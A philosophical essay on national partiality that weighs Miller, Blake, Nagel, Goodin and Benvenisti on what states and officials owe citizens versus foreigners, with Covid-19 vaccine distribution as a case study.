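David Miller has given the best-known defence of partiality based on nationality. In the definition that Brighouse and Swift quote, a nation is a community that exists because its members believe in it. It has a history and a territory, it acts together, and its members think they have traits that distinguish them from other peoples. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that a group creates special duties if it is valuable in itself, does not depend on injustice, and could not be the kind of group it is unless its members recognised such duties. He thinks nations meet all three conditions. They let people see their lives as part of a project that earlier generations began and that they can help direct. He also thinks a common identity makes people willing to pay for social justice and take part in democracy.

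Miller takes this to justify only limited partiality. A state owes negative duties equally to everyone, so it may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to bring its own people large benefits. When it gives help, it may give extra weight to its members. Its duty to help foreigners whose government has failed them is fairly weak and usually comes after social justice at home. Where domestic justice conflicts with fairness to foreigners over trade or the environment, Miller sees a real dilemma and offers no simple rule for resolving it.

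McMahan doubts that what members of a nation have in common can support special duties. Some of them don't share the national values or character, and many foreigners do. A shared value may permit people to favour each other but can hardly require it. Two philosophers who both value rational argument don't owe each other anything on that account, because if they did, either could escape the duty by converting to mysticism. Miller has a partial answer, since on his definition mutual belief holds a nation together and its members need not all be alike. But the dot experiments show how easily people can come to believe that they belong together, so the case for special duties has to rest mainly on the common project.

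A different objection to that project seems to me stronger than McMahan's. Brighouse and Swift point out that most of the goods Miller describes, such as deciding things together and supporting a welfare state, come from sharing a political system, so people can have them with fellow citizens who consider themselves a different nation. And if belonging to a nation is so valuable, it is valuable for everybody. A rich country could use its money to help people elsewhere build a functioning political community, and Miller's argument doesn't explain why it should improve its own instead. Miklós (2009), in *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice*, likewise argues that anyone who appeals to the goods of national life must still show how those goods can override outsiders' claims.

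Nationality is also an awkward basis for deciding whom officials may favour. Many people in Quebec and Scotland regard themselves as members of a nation that is not a sovereign state. If shared nationality justifies favouring people, a federal official from Quebec has a reason to favour Quebecers over Albertans, although her job requires her to treat them alike. Miller can add separate duties of citizenship, but then citizenship rather than nationality explains what the official should do.

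McMahan thinks nationality should matter less in politics than Miller thinks it should. Besides having a nationality, a person can be a southerner, a socialist, a vegetarian and a squash player, and people with several loyalties may find it easier to understand foreigners. He admits that they might also feel less solidarity with their fellow nationals, and he isn't sure that most people could live this way. Those who did would be less willing to die for their group but also less willing to kill for it, and he expects the gain to outweigh the loss.

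### A history of producing benefits together

In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), Thomas Hurka asks what relation makes it appropriate to care more about some people, and how far members of a nation stand in that relation. He argues that the relation is a shared history of producing benefits. People who have done good together have reason to care especially about each other, and citizens have done a great deal of good together through their institutions. A national health service may do less for any one citizen than her parents did, but the people who set it up and pay for it have together helped millions.

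If partiality towards fellow citizens is grounded in what they have produced together, this explains why nationality is different from race, since the members of a race have not, as such, produced anything together. This ground would justify a moderate partiality that depends on what a country's people have achieved, so citizens who had mainly worked together to plunder their neighbours could not appeal to it.

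But people who produced benefits together in the past are not always fellow citizens today. About two and a half million Indians served in the British Indian Army during the Second World War, and most of their descendants are not British citizens. A Polish plumber who has paid British taxes for twenty years has contributed more to the health service than a British citizen who moved to Spain as a child. If newborn citizens inherit a place in the common history, the plumber's children and the soldiers' grandchildren might inherit one too. Hurka's argument therefore supports many degrees of partiality, some towards foreigners, whereas governments usually want a single line between citizens and everyone else. It also doesn't show why people who cooperated in the past should come before people who are now in greater need.

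McMahan has a related account. He thinks that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme have a duty of fair play to do their share in return, and that they owe their nation gratitude for their language, their culture and much of what makes a decent life possible. Unlike a duty to one's sister, this duty of gratitude is to the nation as a whole, and people benefit individual fellow nationals only as members of it. Gratitude is a good reason to maintain museums, roads and courts. It is much less obviously a reason to make a comfortable citizen slightly richer when the money could feed a foreigner, because the nation would flourish just as well without the extra comfort.

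### Subjection to the same coercive laws

Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel base their arguments on what the state does to its citizens, not on what citizens feel or do for each other. Both build on the work of John Rawls, who thought a just society would allow inequalities only if they made its worst-off members as well off as possible. He called this the difference principle and applied it within a single society.

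Blake's *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) begins with the liberal belief that people should be able to direct their own lives. Coercion interferes with this, so a state that coerces people must justify itself to each of them on terms they could not reasonably reject. Laws of property, contract and tax are coercive and largely determine who ends up rich. Suppose one set of laws gives the poorest people 10 and the richest 100, and another gives them 20 and 60. The poorest could reasonably reject the first, since the state would be forcing them to respect property rights that leave them worse off than they need be. Blake infers that a state must care about how much its citizens have relative to each other. He thinks it does not coerce foreigners in this way, so it need not have the same concern for them.

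Nagel adds a condition in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). The state makes its citizens obey the law and claims to make it in their name, so they are both its subjects and, supposedly, its joint authors. Nagel thinks this double role creates a special presumption against inequalities that arise from luck, such as having rich parents. Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, suggests a reason that Nagel doesn't spell out. Millions of harmless transactions may produce an inequality for which no individual is to blame. But a state that can make and enforce decisions is a collective agent, and if it acts in our name, we may share responsibility for the inequalities its laws allow. On this view, without such an agent nobody is responsible, so there is no injustice.

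Both arguments concern inequality among people who live under the same laws, and they would justify redistribution from rich citizens to poor ones. They provide no general reason to give extra weight to every benefit a citizen receives. For example, they wouldn't justify a British minister making wealthy Britons a little wealthier before feeding people in Burundi.

The best objection to Blake is that states do coerce foreigners. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, points to the guards and fences that keep people out of countries they want to enter. Blake had considered this and replied that different kinds of coercion need different justifications. Abizadeh asks what makes domestic coercion special. It can't be the effect on people's prospects, since borders affect those prospects so much that migrants risk their lives to cross them. If the answer is that a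 legal system regulates coercion at home but not abroad, a state could escape the demands of equality by coercing foreigners lawlessly, which Abizadeh rightly finds perverse.

He makes a similar objection to Nagel, who wrote of immigration policy: "Since no acceptance is demanded of them, no justification is required." On this principle, a tyrant who did not claim to rule on his subjects' behalf would owe them less than one who did. Nagel answers that even colonial governments claimed in some sense to rule in their subjects' name, because they expected people to uphold the laws. But if that is enough, immigration law may also need to be justified to migrants, since a state that turns a migrant away usually claims a right to do so and expects him to respect it. Miklosi concludes that, on Nagel's own account of authority, standards of justice apply to the whole system of states, and not just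 to each state separately.

Blake's reply is still partly right. Keeping someone out of Britain is different from controlling what they may own, what they must pay and how they may earn a living. It may call for a different justification, but it does need one. An official who decides visa applications uses the state's power on foreigners every day, and so owes them more of an explanation than an official who runs schools.

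Klosko (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, finds a gap earlier in both arguments. Even the poorest citizens have a good reason to accept a coercive state, because nobody can live freely without the security it provides. Blake therefore doesn't need economic equality to win their consent, and Klosko thinks he uses it "almost as a bribe". Klosko would fill the gap with political rights. Citizens have to cooperate in producing security and other public goods, so all of them should have a say in how the state provides these. They can't have a meaningful say without some limit on inequality. This is plausible, though a democracy can work well with more inequality than Rawls would have allowed. Klosko leaves open how duties to fellow citizens weigh against duties to the global poor.

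### What Nagel allows to stop at the border

Nagel argued only that egalitarian justice stops at the border, though people sometimes take him to have shown that rich countries owe poor ones nothing. As *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains, he thinks we have humanitarian duties to all human beings, which require us to meet their basic needs. These duties have a threshold. They depend on how badly off people are, whereas egalitarian duties depend on how much less people have than others. Blake makes much the same distinction between absolute and relative deprivation.

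According to Klosko, income per head in 2006 was about $43,500 in Sweden and $260 in Niger, where 61% of people lived on less than a dollar a day. Suppose that people in Niger could meet their basic needs on $1,000 a year. Until they reached that level, Nagel's humanitarian duties would still apply to them, so his reasons for rejecting global equality do not excuse ignoring a famine. Once they reached it, Swedes would still be more than forty times richer. That gap would be unjust if egalitarian justice were global, but on Nagel's view it would not be unjust in itself.

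Nagel's distinction between two kinds of duty doesn't settle which a government should fulfill when it can't afford both. Sweden, for example, could spend the same money on reducing inequality at home or on food in Niger, where it would do much more good. Brighouse and Swift suggest that even valuable forms of partiality may go too far while some people lack what they need to survive. Miller usually puts social justice at home first when another government has failed its own people.

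### How far partiality may go

McMahan's limits on partiality depend on what an agent is doing to the people she doesn't favour. She has the most freedom to be partial when she is giving benefits she has no duty to give. A mother may buy her son an expensive present even if spending the money on toys for poorer children would do more good. She has less freedom to favour him when a benefit should go to whoever needs or deserves it, and favouring him when filling a public post is nepotism.

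Most people think a mother who can prevent harm may save her own child rather than two strangers' children. In the formula, she may give each of the strangers' children a weight *w* of less than half. But she may not kill an innocent child to provide organs for two of her own, so there is a constraint on what she may do for them. McMahan thinks these restrictions are tighter for fellow nationals, because nationality is a weaker basis for partiality than parenthood. A government's *w* should then be closer to 1 than a mother's, though he gives no figure.

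During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments could prevent harm, but not for everyone at once. Gadomski, Beaton and colleagues (2021) accept that a state may show some partiality to its own people, but argue that hoarding vaccines and treatments went beyond this. A government that vaccinates its own nurses before foreign ones acts rather like the mother who rescues her child. If it then buys several doses for every healthy young citizen while nurses elsewhere have none, it prefers a small reduction in risk at home to a much larger one abroad, and only a very low *w* could justify that.

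Strong partiality need not make groups hostile. McMahan observes that great families were once much like nations. They had territories and mythical ancestors, and were convinced of their own superiority. Most modern families no longer compete for power, but parents are still intensely partial to their children. He hopes that nations can change in the same way.

### From citizens to officials

When Mark Carney became governor of the Bank of England in 2013, he was a citizen of Canada but not of Britain, and he had played little part in building British institutions. Yet nobody thought he could set British interest rates to suit Canada. His duty to the British came from his job. Likewise, a British-born official who feels nothing for Britain has the same duties as a patriotic colleague.

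The arguments from nationality and shared history are hard to apply to officials. Scheffler's explanation is about people who are in a relationship and have reason to value it. An official acts on behalf of citizens who share a relationship, whether or not she belongs to it or values it. Her own attachments would often give her the wrong reasons, since she must treat citizens she dislikes exactly as she treats her friends.

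Citizens could pass on to their officials their own reasons for favouring one another. It seems right that a mother who may favour her son may also appoint a trustee to spend her money on him, even if the trustee doesn't love the boy. But the trustee has no more freedom than she had. If she could not take another child's medicine for her son, the trustee can't either, and if she has debts, the trustee must pay them before buying the boy presents. So if citizens have humanitarian duties to foreigners as well as special duties to each other, their partiality gives officials no reason to attend only to the special duties.

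It also matters whether citizens have a duty to favour each other or only a permission. An official can help them fulfil a duty. If they have only a permission, they might choose not to use it, so the official would have to find out what they had chosen before acting on it. Miller claims that there is a duty. McMahan also claims this, on grounds of fair play and gratitude, but thinks that shared values could support at most a permission.

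The kinds of interest that citizens may favour could also be limited. Davis, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, gives the example of a colleague, whose interests we have reason to promote at work but not after he leaves for another job. If what citizens share is a political system, they may have special claims to legal protection, schooling and a vote, but not to cheaper clothes or holidays. Much of what governments call the national interest consists of benefits like cheaper clothes and holidays.

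Blake's and Nagel's arguments fit officials better than the other arguments do. Officials write and enforce the laws that need justifying, so the duty to justify them falls directly on the state and doesn't depend on citizens' feelings for each other. One of the differences Brighouse and Swift see between families and nations is also smaller in the case of officials. Citizens are not each other's helpless dependants, but they do depend on their officials, since nobody else can run their courts or defend their borders. An asylum seeker in a detention centre also depends on officials, perhaps more completely than any citizen does.

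### Vance, Francis and the order of love

JD Vance, the US vice president, defended a version of this position in a Fox News interview that Armas (2025) dates to 29 January 2025. Speaking "As an American leader, but also just as an American citizen", he said that "your compassion belongs first to your fellow citizens" (Word on Fire, 2025). He called it a Christian idea to love your family first, then your neighbour, your community and your fellow citizens, and only then turn to the rest of the world. He added that this did not mean hating foreigners. When the former British MP Rory Stewart called this more pagan than Christian, Vance told him to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "order of love". First Things' *JD Vance States the Obvious About Ordo Amoris* reproduces an exchange in which Vance asked whether Stewart really thought he owed the same to a stranger thousands of miles away as to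 his own children.

Francis (2025) used the same Latin phrase, without naming Vance, in *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops*, which he wrote to the American bishops on 10 February about mass deportations. "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests", he wrote, and Christians discover the true order of love by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller rescues an injured stranger. Francis accepted that a nation may protect itself from people who have committed violent or serious crimes and may regulate migration, but not through "the privilege of some and the sacrifice of others". He said that deporting people who had fled extreme poverty or persecution damaged their dignity.

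Vance's question to Stewart was easy because almost everyone agrees that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. To apply this to immigration policy, he needed to show that a compatriot is enough like a child, and that a leader may act on citizens' loyalties as if they were his own. He skips the second step by saying that he speaks as both a leader and a citizen. Ranking people's claims also leaves open how much more those at the top count. A government would put its citizens first whether it weighted a foreigner at 0.9 of a citizen or at 0.01.

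In his letter, Francis also doesn't say whether parents may favour their children or how a state should divide a limited budget, and the Samaritan did not have to choose between the injured man and his own family. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose account of charity underlies much of this tradition, discussed such choices in the *Summa theologiae*. He thought we should help those closest to us first, other things being equal, but that we should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before our own father, if the father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer and another needs help more, he thought no general rule could settle whom to help and left the decision to the judgment of a prudent person.

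## The view that borders only divide up duties owed to everyone

Miller, McMahan and Blake try to explain why a state should treat its own citizens better than foreigners. In his 1988 article, Goodin points out that in some ways states treat their citizens worse than foreigners, and that hardly anyone objects. He thinks the explanation for this leads to a different view, on which a state's duties to its citizens are only its share of the duties that everyone owes to everyone. On this view, a Swede and a Nigerien have equally strong claims to help, but each should normally take his claim to his own government.

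### What states may do only to their own citizens

International law, as Goodin describes it, lets a state conscript its citizens even when they live abroad, but not foreigners who live on its territory. A state may tax its citizens abroad, but not foreigners abroad on what they earn there. If the British government needs a private ship to supply troops in the South Atlantic, it may requisition a British-registered ship in Dutch waters but, except in an extreme emergency, not a Dutch one in British waters. It may let a factory's fumes harm people in Britain, but not people across a border. American law set a $560 million cap on what the operator of a nuclear reactor would have to pay after an accident. If a reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada, Goodin says, the cap would not have limited the damages due to Canadians under international law.

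He doesn't claim that foreigners do better overall, since states protect their citizens abroad, guarantee them basic necessities, and shut foreigners out of voting and many jobs. He is interested in a pattern in which a state seems to have stronger positive duties to its citizens than to foreigners, but weaker negative ones.

This is odd if citizenship works like friendship. A good friend is more willing than a stranger to help you and more reluctant to harm you. So if a special relationship only strengthens the duties we already have, a government should be more careful about poisoning its own people's air than its neighbours'. The pattern is just as hard to explain if special relationships create new duties, as a lease does between landlord and tenant, because some of those new duties ought to be duties not to harm.

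Goodin uses the law as a rough guide to what people think is right, but it is a weak guide for some of his examples. A government that lets factories poison its citizens may be acting lawfully and still be wronging them. The law is also less tidy than his list suggests, since the United States, as he notes, has conscripted foreigners who live there permanently. But the tax example is enough for his purpose. Most people think that Britain may tax the British, but not Norwegians in Norway, to pay for its hospitals.

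### Why a state is not a club for mutual benefit

The obvious explanation is that citizens pay taxes and may have to fight in exchange for protection, roads and hospitals. Foreigners receive none of these benefits, so the state may not tax or conscript them. On this view, a state is a club whose members all expect to gain from belonging. Goodin thinks the other explanations can't account for the pattern without this one.

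But if states are clubs of this kind, they choose their members badly. A guest worker who has paid taxes for many years may have put in far more than he has taken out, so the club should admit him, yet many states refuse. Someone born with a severe disability may cost the other members more than she ever contributes. The club should give her nothing, but states make her a citizen, and most people think they are right to do so.

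A defender of the club could say that disability benefits are a kind of insurance. Goodin answers that people born without a congenital disability have no selfish reason to insure against one. They might want cover for their future children, but that would not explain why people who expect no children should pay. The defender could also say that working out each person's balance would cost too much, so birthplace and parentage have to serve as a rough guide. That holds for most people, but a state could easily identify a guest worker with a long record of paying tax.

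Disability is a stronger objection than the treatment of guest workers to the view that a state is a club for mutual benefit. A state that exploits guest workers may just be breaking the club's rules. But when we approve of a state looking after people who will never contribute as much as they receive, we reject the rule that benefits must be earned by contributing.

### The lifeguard

Goodin asks us to imagine hundreds of people on a beach watching a swimmer drown. All of them have a duty to see that he is saved, but if they all rush in, they will get in each other's way and several people may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the duty falls on her. She may have been hired because she swims well, but her duty comes from having the job, so a stronger swimmer nearby should normally leave the rescue to her. If she is bad at the job, her employers should replace her, and if she is obviously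 bungling a rescue, other people should step in.

Hospitals use the same method when they assign each patient a doctor. A hospital with 20 patients could have every doctor spend a twentieth of his time on each, but patients do better with a doctor who knows their case. Some doctors are better than others, but "any one is better than all at once". Goodin thinks governments are like these doctors. In his view, every person in the world has a claim on everybody else, and borders assign each person a government to meet that claim. Which government a person gets is mostly a historical accident.

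This explains the pattern he started from. The British government has the job of looking after the British as a group, so it may make some of them pay for things that benefit the rest. Nobody has given it the job of looking after Norwegians, so it may not tax them, even for their own good. It still may not harm them. The duty to rescue a swimmer has to be assigned to someone because hundreds of people can't all do it at once, but they can all refrain from drowning him, so the duty not to harm never needed dividing up.

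Goodin says little about how a duty passes from individuals to a government. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016), in *The Transfer of Duties*, describe a poor community of 100 people in which an earthquake ruins ten of them. None of the other 90 can do much alone, but together they could feed and house the victims. Each can meet her duty by doing what she reasonably can to set up a capable group, wanting it to act on her behalf, telling it so, and making sure she has good reason to believe it will. The group then assigns tasks, such as baking ten loaves or housing two victims. If it fails to act, anyone who discovers this acquires a new duty.

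Collins and Lawford-Smith also argue that group members who are given tasks must use them to make sure the group does its duty. This may mean encouraging a baker who has given up, or baking his loaves for him. By the same reasoning, an official whose government neglects people it ought to help has a reason to press for a change of policy as well as do her own job properly. The argument doesn't settle whether she may act against her instructions.

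### People without a protector

Goodin thinks that a government may press its own citizens' interests only if everyone else has a competent government to do the same for them. Similarly, a lawyer may argue one side of a case as hard as he can because the other side has a lawyer too. If the other side has none, he may be helping to produce an injustice.

Stateless people and refugees have no state assigned to protect them. Goodin compares them to a patient whom a hospital has admitted but not assigned to a doctor. No particular doctor has failed him, but all of them are responsible for him until one takes him on. Similarly, states are jointly responsible for finding a refugee a home, although no single state has to provide it. Goodin adds that it would be wrong for any state to press its citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people who have nobody to speak for them. A state also does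 nothing wrong by taking in refugees who will cost it money, whereas a club for mutual benefit would have to turn them away.

A duty shared by all states but assigned to none is easy to neglect, because each government can wait for another to act. Goodin gives no formula for dividing refugees among states, but he says that states which want to attend only to their own citizens must make sure that everyone has a protector. Similarly, bathers who don't want to be responsible for rescues have to appoint a lifeguard.

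States too poor to protect their people raise a larger problem. Goodin says it makes no sense to make a government responsible for millions of people without giving it the means to look after them. Where this has happened, he thinks other states should help, or the borders or the distribution of resources should change. Miller had objected that the theory puts badly-off people in charge of other badly-off people. Goodin accepts this as a criticism of existing borders that follows from his own theory. Other critics said that a very poor country ought then to volunteer to become a rich country's colony. He replies that this would follow only if its people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power really served them. He thinks the idea seems absurd because at least one of these conditions is false.

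The theory also seems to ask too much of individuals. Well-off Swedes know that their welfare state would feed their children if they did not, so the theory may imply that they should send all their food to people starving in Africa. Goodin answers that one of their more important duties is to organise politically, so that Sweden as a whole takes on the responsibility. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open what they should do if they campaign for years and Sweden still does too little.

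Most governments would fail Goodin's test. Barry's *Local Priorities, Universal Priorities, and Enabling Harm* gives the example of a rich country that spends a lot on slightly improving a stretch of road, when the same money could save many hundreds of lives by providing sanitation or clean water in a poorer country. Most people think the rich country may improve the road, and perhaps that it must. If the poorer country can't provide clean water for itself, Goodin's theory implies that the rich country should often fund the water before the road. Goodin concludes that in the world as it is, giving priority to compatriots is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong.

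### Whether the bond between citizens is only administrative

Goodin calls special responsibilities "an administrative device", but many philosophers think this misses what matters about them. As Barry recounts, Bernard Williams mocked the idea that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger needs an impartial reason to save his wife. If he saved her because more people survive when husbands look after their own wives, he would have made the right choice, but for a reason no wife would find reassuring. Miller and other theorists of nationality make a similar objection about citizenship. They think fellow nationals have special duties to each other whether or not the arrangement is good for the world.

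The complaint is much stronger for marriage than for citizenship. Goodin remarks that the best arguments for partiality concern people's attachments to particular persons and projects, and that these arguments give little support to favouring millions of strangers. His theory still gives national feeling a role. If people like helping those who share their language or history, they will probably look after each other well, and this may be a good reason to draw a border around them, although the feeling is not the source of their duties.

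An administrative bond may be what we want between officials and citizens. A patient doesn't mind if the hospital assigned her doctor by rota, though she would mind if her husband had been assigned to her that way. Her relationship with the official who decides her pension claim is more like her relationship with her doctor.

The two views differ when the system breaks down. Suppose a British official can help either a Briton or a foreigner who has no working government, and both need help equally. If the bond between citizens matters in itself, she still has a reason to choose the Briton. On Goodin's view, she has little of that reason left, because the foreigner has nobody else to turn to.

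### Where dividing the work helps

The whole argument depends on the factual claim that people do better when each government concentrates on its own citizens. This is often true. Officials in Kenya's education ministry know which languages the pupils speak and which districts are short of teachers, and if the schools are bad, Kenyan parents can vote against their own government but not against a Swedish minister. If 190 governments shared responsibility for Kenyan schools, each could blame the others. *Nationalism in New Zealand Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* lists direct accountability among the standard reasons for leaving protection to nation states, together with the solidarity that helps a government mobilise its people in a health crisis.

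Barry suggests that trade policy could be another example, since the world might do better if each government set trade rules for the benefit of its own citizens than under any feasible alternative. This is plausible for the many tariffs that mostly hurt the country imposing them, but less so for export subsidies, which can take markets away from farmers in poorer countries.

Local knowledge and accountability are also better reasons for letting Kenyans run their schools than for making them pay the whole cost. Sweden could send money and leave the decisions to Kenyan officials. This might weaken accountability a little, since the officials would have to please donors as well as parents, but parents can't hold a school accountable for much if it has no money.

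### Ten states and a shared benefit

Concentrating on one's own citizens works badly when most of the benefit of an action goes to other countries. Suppose each of ten states can pay 5 for research on a disease, and each payment produces a benefit of 1 for every state, itself included. Each payment then produces 10 in total, but a government that counts only its own citizens would lose 4 by paying, whatever the others do. So none of them pays, although each would be 5 better off if they all did.

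A government can make the better choice even if it gives foreigners less weight than its own citizens. If it gives foreigners a weight of *w*, it values its payment at 1 + 9*w*, which is more than 5 when *w* is above 4/9, or about 0.44. Above that weight, it would pay even if no other state did.

Governments that care only about their own people could also sign a treaty. If six states agreed to pay, each would receive 6, for a net gain of 1, but the four that stayed out would receive 6 without paying anything. Every state would rather be one of those four. If one of the six left, the other five would only break even, so it couldn't rely on them to continue. A treaty might therefore hold at six members without growing, for a total gain of 30 instead of the 50 possible if all ten paid. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions have much the same structure.

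Goodin could accept all of this. On his theory, each task should go to whoever will do it well, and for some tasks that may be an international body. But then governments could all look after their own citizens perfectly and still neglect things that everybody needs.

### Who got the Covid-19 vaccines

For most of 2021 there was not enough Covid-19 vaccine for everyone, and governments mainly bought it for their own people. By 15 November 2020, before mass vaccination began, countries had reserved 7.48 billion doses from 13 manufacturers, according to an analysis by Anthony So and Joshua Woo of Johns Hopkins University (HealthDay News, 2020). High-income countries, with 14% of the world's population, had reserved 51% of them. According to *COVID-19 vaccine inequity in African low-income countries*, the United States had secured 800 million doses by mid-August 2020 and Britain had ordered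 340 million, while low-income countries began buying only in January 2021, through the African Union.

Rich countries bought so much vaccine partly out of caution. *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* says that some had ordered about five doses per person by August 2020, when nobody knew which vaccines would work. They overestimated the chance of failure and bought too much. Ordering several vaccines was a reasonable precaution for any one government, but when all the governments that could afford it did the same, they left little for other countries.

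The 20 low-income and lower-middle-income countries studied in *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) began vaccinating one to four months after the United States, with Indonesia starting in mid-January 2021 and Zambia in mid-April. Richer and poorer countries differed much more in how many doses they gave than in when they started. By 1 October 2021, high-income and upper-middle-income countries had given on average more than 100 doses per 100 people, lower-middle-income countries slightly more than 40, and low-income countries 3.6. By 25 December, according to *A Global Study on the Correlates of Gross Domestic Product*, 57.4% of the world's population but only 8.3% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose.

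Three groups of researchers have modelled the harm from this inequality, each asking a different question. Gozzi and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to each country's recorded deaths from October 2020 to October 2021, then reran it with vaccination at the American rate per head. That rate would have prevented between 54% and 94% of the deaths, depending on the country. Starting vaccination on the same date as the United States, with no extra doses, would have prevented between 6% and 50%.

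Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled 185 countries and territories and estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had aimed to cover 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had aimed for 40% in every country. Meeting the COVAX target would have prevented about another 157,000 deaths, and meeting the WHO target about another 599,000. The WHO figure includes 200,000 deaths in low-income countries, more than vaccines actually prevented there.

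Both models give poorer countries more doses without taking any from richer ones, so they measure the harm done by the shortage but can't show whether sharing the existing doses would have been better overall. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) held the supply fixed. It simulated 152 countries, pooling all the doses from the start of 2021 and dividing them in proportion to each country's unvaccinated population. In the simulation, worldwide deaths fell by 1.3 million, or about 13%. They fell by 39% in low-income countries but rose by 22% in high-income ones.

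Moore and colleagues conclude that distributing vaccines by need benefits everyone, but this scenario does not support that conclusion. The rich countries would have been worse off unless they had kept social restrictions for longer, and the model's predictions about how people would have behaved are, as the researchers say, highly speculative. *Optimal COVID-19 Vaccine Sharing Between Two Nations* also casts doubt on the slogan that nobody is safe until everyone is. In its model of two similar countries with a lot of travel between them, the one that makes the vaccine has the fewest deaths if it reduces travel and keeps every dose until it has vaccinated its whole population.

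So national and global welfare seem to have conflicted. Watson and colleagues put deaths in high-income countries at about 2.5 million from the start of the pandemic to December 2021. If pooling had raised that total by 22%, about 550,000 more people would have died in those countries. That is probably too high, because pooling could not have affected deaths in 2020. To produce a net saving of 1.3 million lives, pooling must then have saved about 1.85 million elsewhere. An official who counted only lives would favour keeping the doses only if *w* was below 550,000 ÷ 1,850,000, or about 0.3. This estimate combines figures from two models and should be treated with caution, but it suggests that an official could have favoured pooling without counting foreigners even half as much as citizens.

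The model leaves out some important factors by assuming that poor countries could have delivered the extra doses quickly, that people would have accepted them, and that the total supply would have stayed the same. Rich governments spent heavily on developing vaccines, and their voters might have been less willing to pay if their own country had no claim to the first doses. Moore and colleagues suggest that sharing might instead have increased supply, because governments that already had plenty of vaccine had little reason to expand production. Nobody knows which effect would have been larger.

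### Crisis nationalism

*Crisis Nationalism* (Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues, 2021) defines its title term as favouring one's compatriots during a global emergency. In ordinary times, a rich state usually favours its citizens' less urgent interests over foreigners' more urgent ones, and it is fairly easy to say when this has gone too far. In a pandemic, both citizens and foreigners may die, so favouring citizens looks easier to defend. Miller imagined such a case in 2007, in which there was too little flu vaccine for everyone. He thought a government could treat all its own vulnerable citizens before sending any surplus abroad, even if some foreigners were in greater danger.

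Beaton and colleagues argue that every plausible defence of partiality has limits, which still apply in an emergency. The limits are strictest on Goodin's view, because partiality has to serve everyone. His view might allow a country to keep more than an equal share of vaccine because it has many old people or weak hospitals, but not because it can pay more. Arguments from nationality or shared institutions allow more partiality. Even so, Beaton and colleagues think partiality becomes hard to defend if it denies other countries an equivalent chance to protect themselves, makes existing injustice worse, or is possible only because of unfair advantages.

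They also argue that buying up scarce medicine deprives other people of it and is therefore worse than failing to help them. This is too simple. A government that orders vaccine early doesn't directly harm anyone, and its money may help to get the vaccine made. But it does more than fail to help, because nobody else can buy the doses it takes. Barry has a category for cases in between, which he calls enabling harm. His examples include a migration policy that draws doctors away from countries that need them. He thinks a state may favour its own people less when it enables harm than when it merely fails to prevent it, but more than when it does the harm itself. This seems about right for vaccines.

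Beaton and colleagues accept that the duties can genuinely conflict, and ask governments to act in good faith when they then favor their own citizens. A government that keeps vaccine for its own people should make up for it in other ways, for example by suspending patents or giving economic aid to countries that have had to lock down because they lacked vaccine. They admit that good faith is hard to define. A government could meet the requirement with a sincere debate and a modest donation, which would do little for a country that received the vaccine nine months late.

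A limit based on timing would be easier to check. Moore and colleagues also simulated a policy in which each country shared doses only after vaccinating everyone over 65 who would accept one. Sharing at that stage, or pooling doses from the start, produced much larger gains than waiting until a country had vaccinated everyone over 40. By the time most countries reached that later point, many poor countries had already had large outbreaks. Miller's government could have protected its most vulnerable citizens first, as he thought it should, and still have sent its surplus abroad early enough to save many lives.

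## The view that states are also trustees for people abroad

Goodin's theory gives a foreigner a claim on the British government mainly when nobody else is looking after her. But a Kenyan with a competent government can still lose her job because of a rule made in London, and her own ministers may be unable to do anything about it. Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli international lawyer, thinks the officials who make such a rule owe her something directly. He keeps the old idea that a state holds its power in trust for its citizens, but adds everyone else its decisions affect as beneficiaries with much weaker claims.

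### The estate and the apartment

Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, argues that sovereignty used to be like owning a large estate, separated from the next property by rivers or deserts. Now it is more like owning a small apartment in a crowded high-rise with two hundred families and no way to move out. The apartment owner still decides what happens in her own rooms, but unlike the estate owner, she has to think about the neighbours before playing the trumpet at midnight. Benvenisti likewise wants to keep sovereign states and doesn't propose handing their powers to global institutions.

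Living close together does not by itself create duties, since a government could respond by bargaining harder. The constitutional theorist Mattias Kumm similarly argues in *Constitutionalism and the Cosmopolitan State* that interdependence gives states a practical reason to cooperate but doesn't limit their authority. Benvenisti therefore needs moral premises, and summarises three of them in *AJIL Symposium*.

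One argument for this view is based on self-determination. People want to govern themselves to have some control over their lives, but a nation that decides everything alone can take that control away from others. For example, people may vote in fair elections while a government upstream decides how much water their farmers will get.

Another argument for this view is that all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently from its own citizens. Kennan started from the premise that a government is the agent of its own society, whereas Benvenisti asks what justifies excluding everyone else.

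The last premise is that the earth belongs to everybody, so a state that keeps part of it owes everyone else an explanation. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, finds this idea in Cicero, who compared the world to a theatre in which a spectator has a right to her seat during the show but doesn't own the building.

Christopher McCrudden, a professor of human rights law, complains in *AJIL Symposium* that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal worth, which makes it hard to tell what follows from their equality. He also objects that Benvenisti treats national territory as the result of a "collective regulatory decision at the global level" without any evidence that humanity ever made one. The historical objection is correct but does little to weaken Benvenisti's argument. If nobody originally had a better claim than anyone else to a piece of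 land, whoever fences it off owes the others a reason, whether or not there was ever a collective decision to divide the land.

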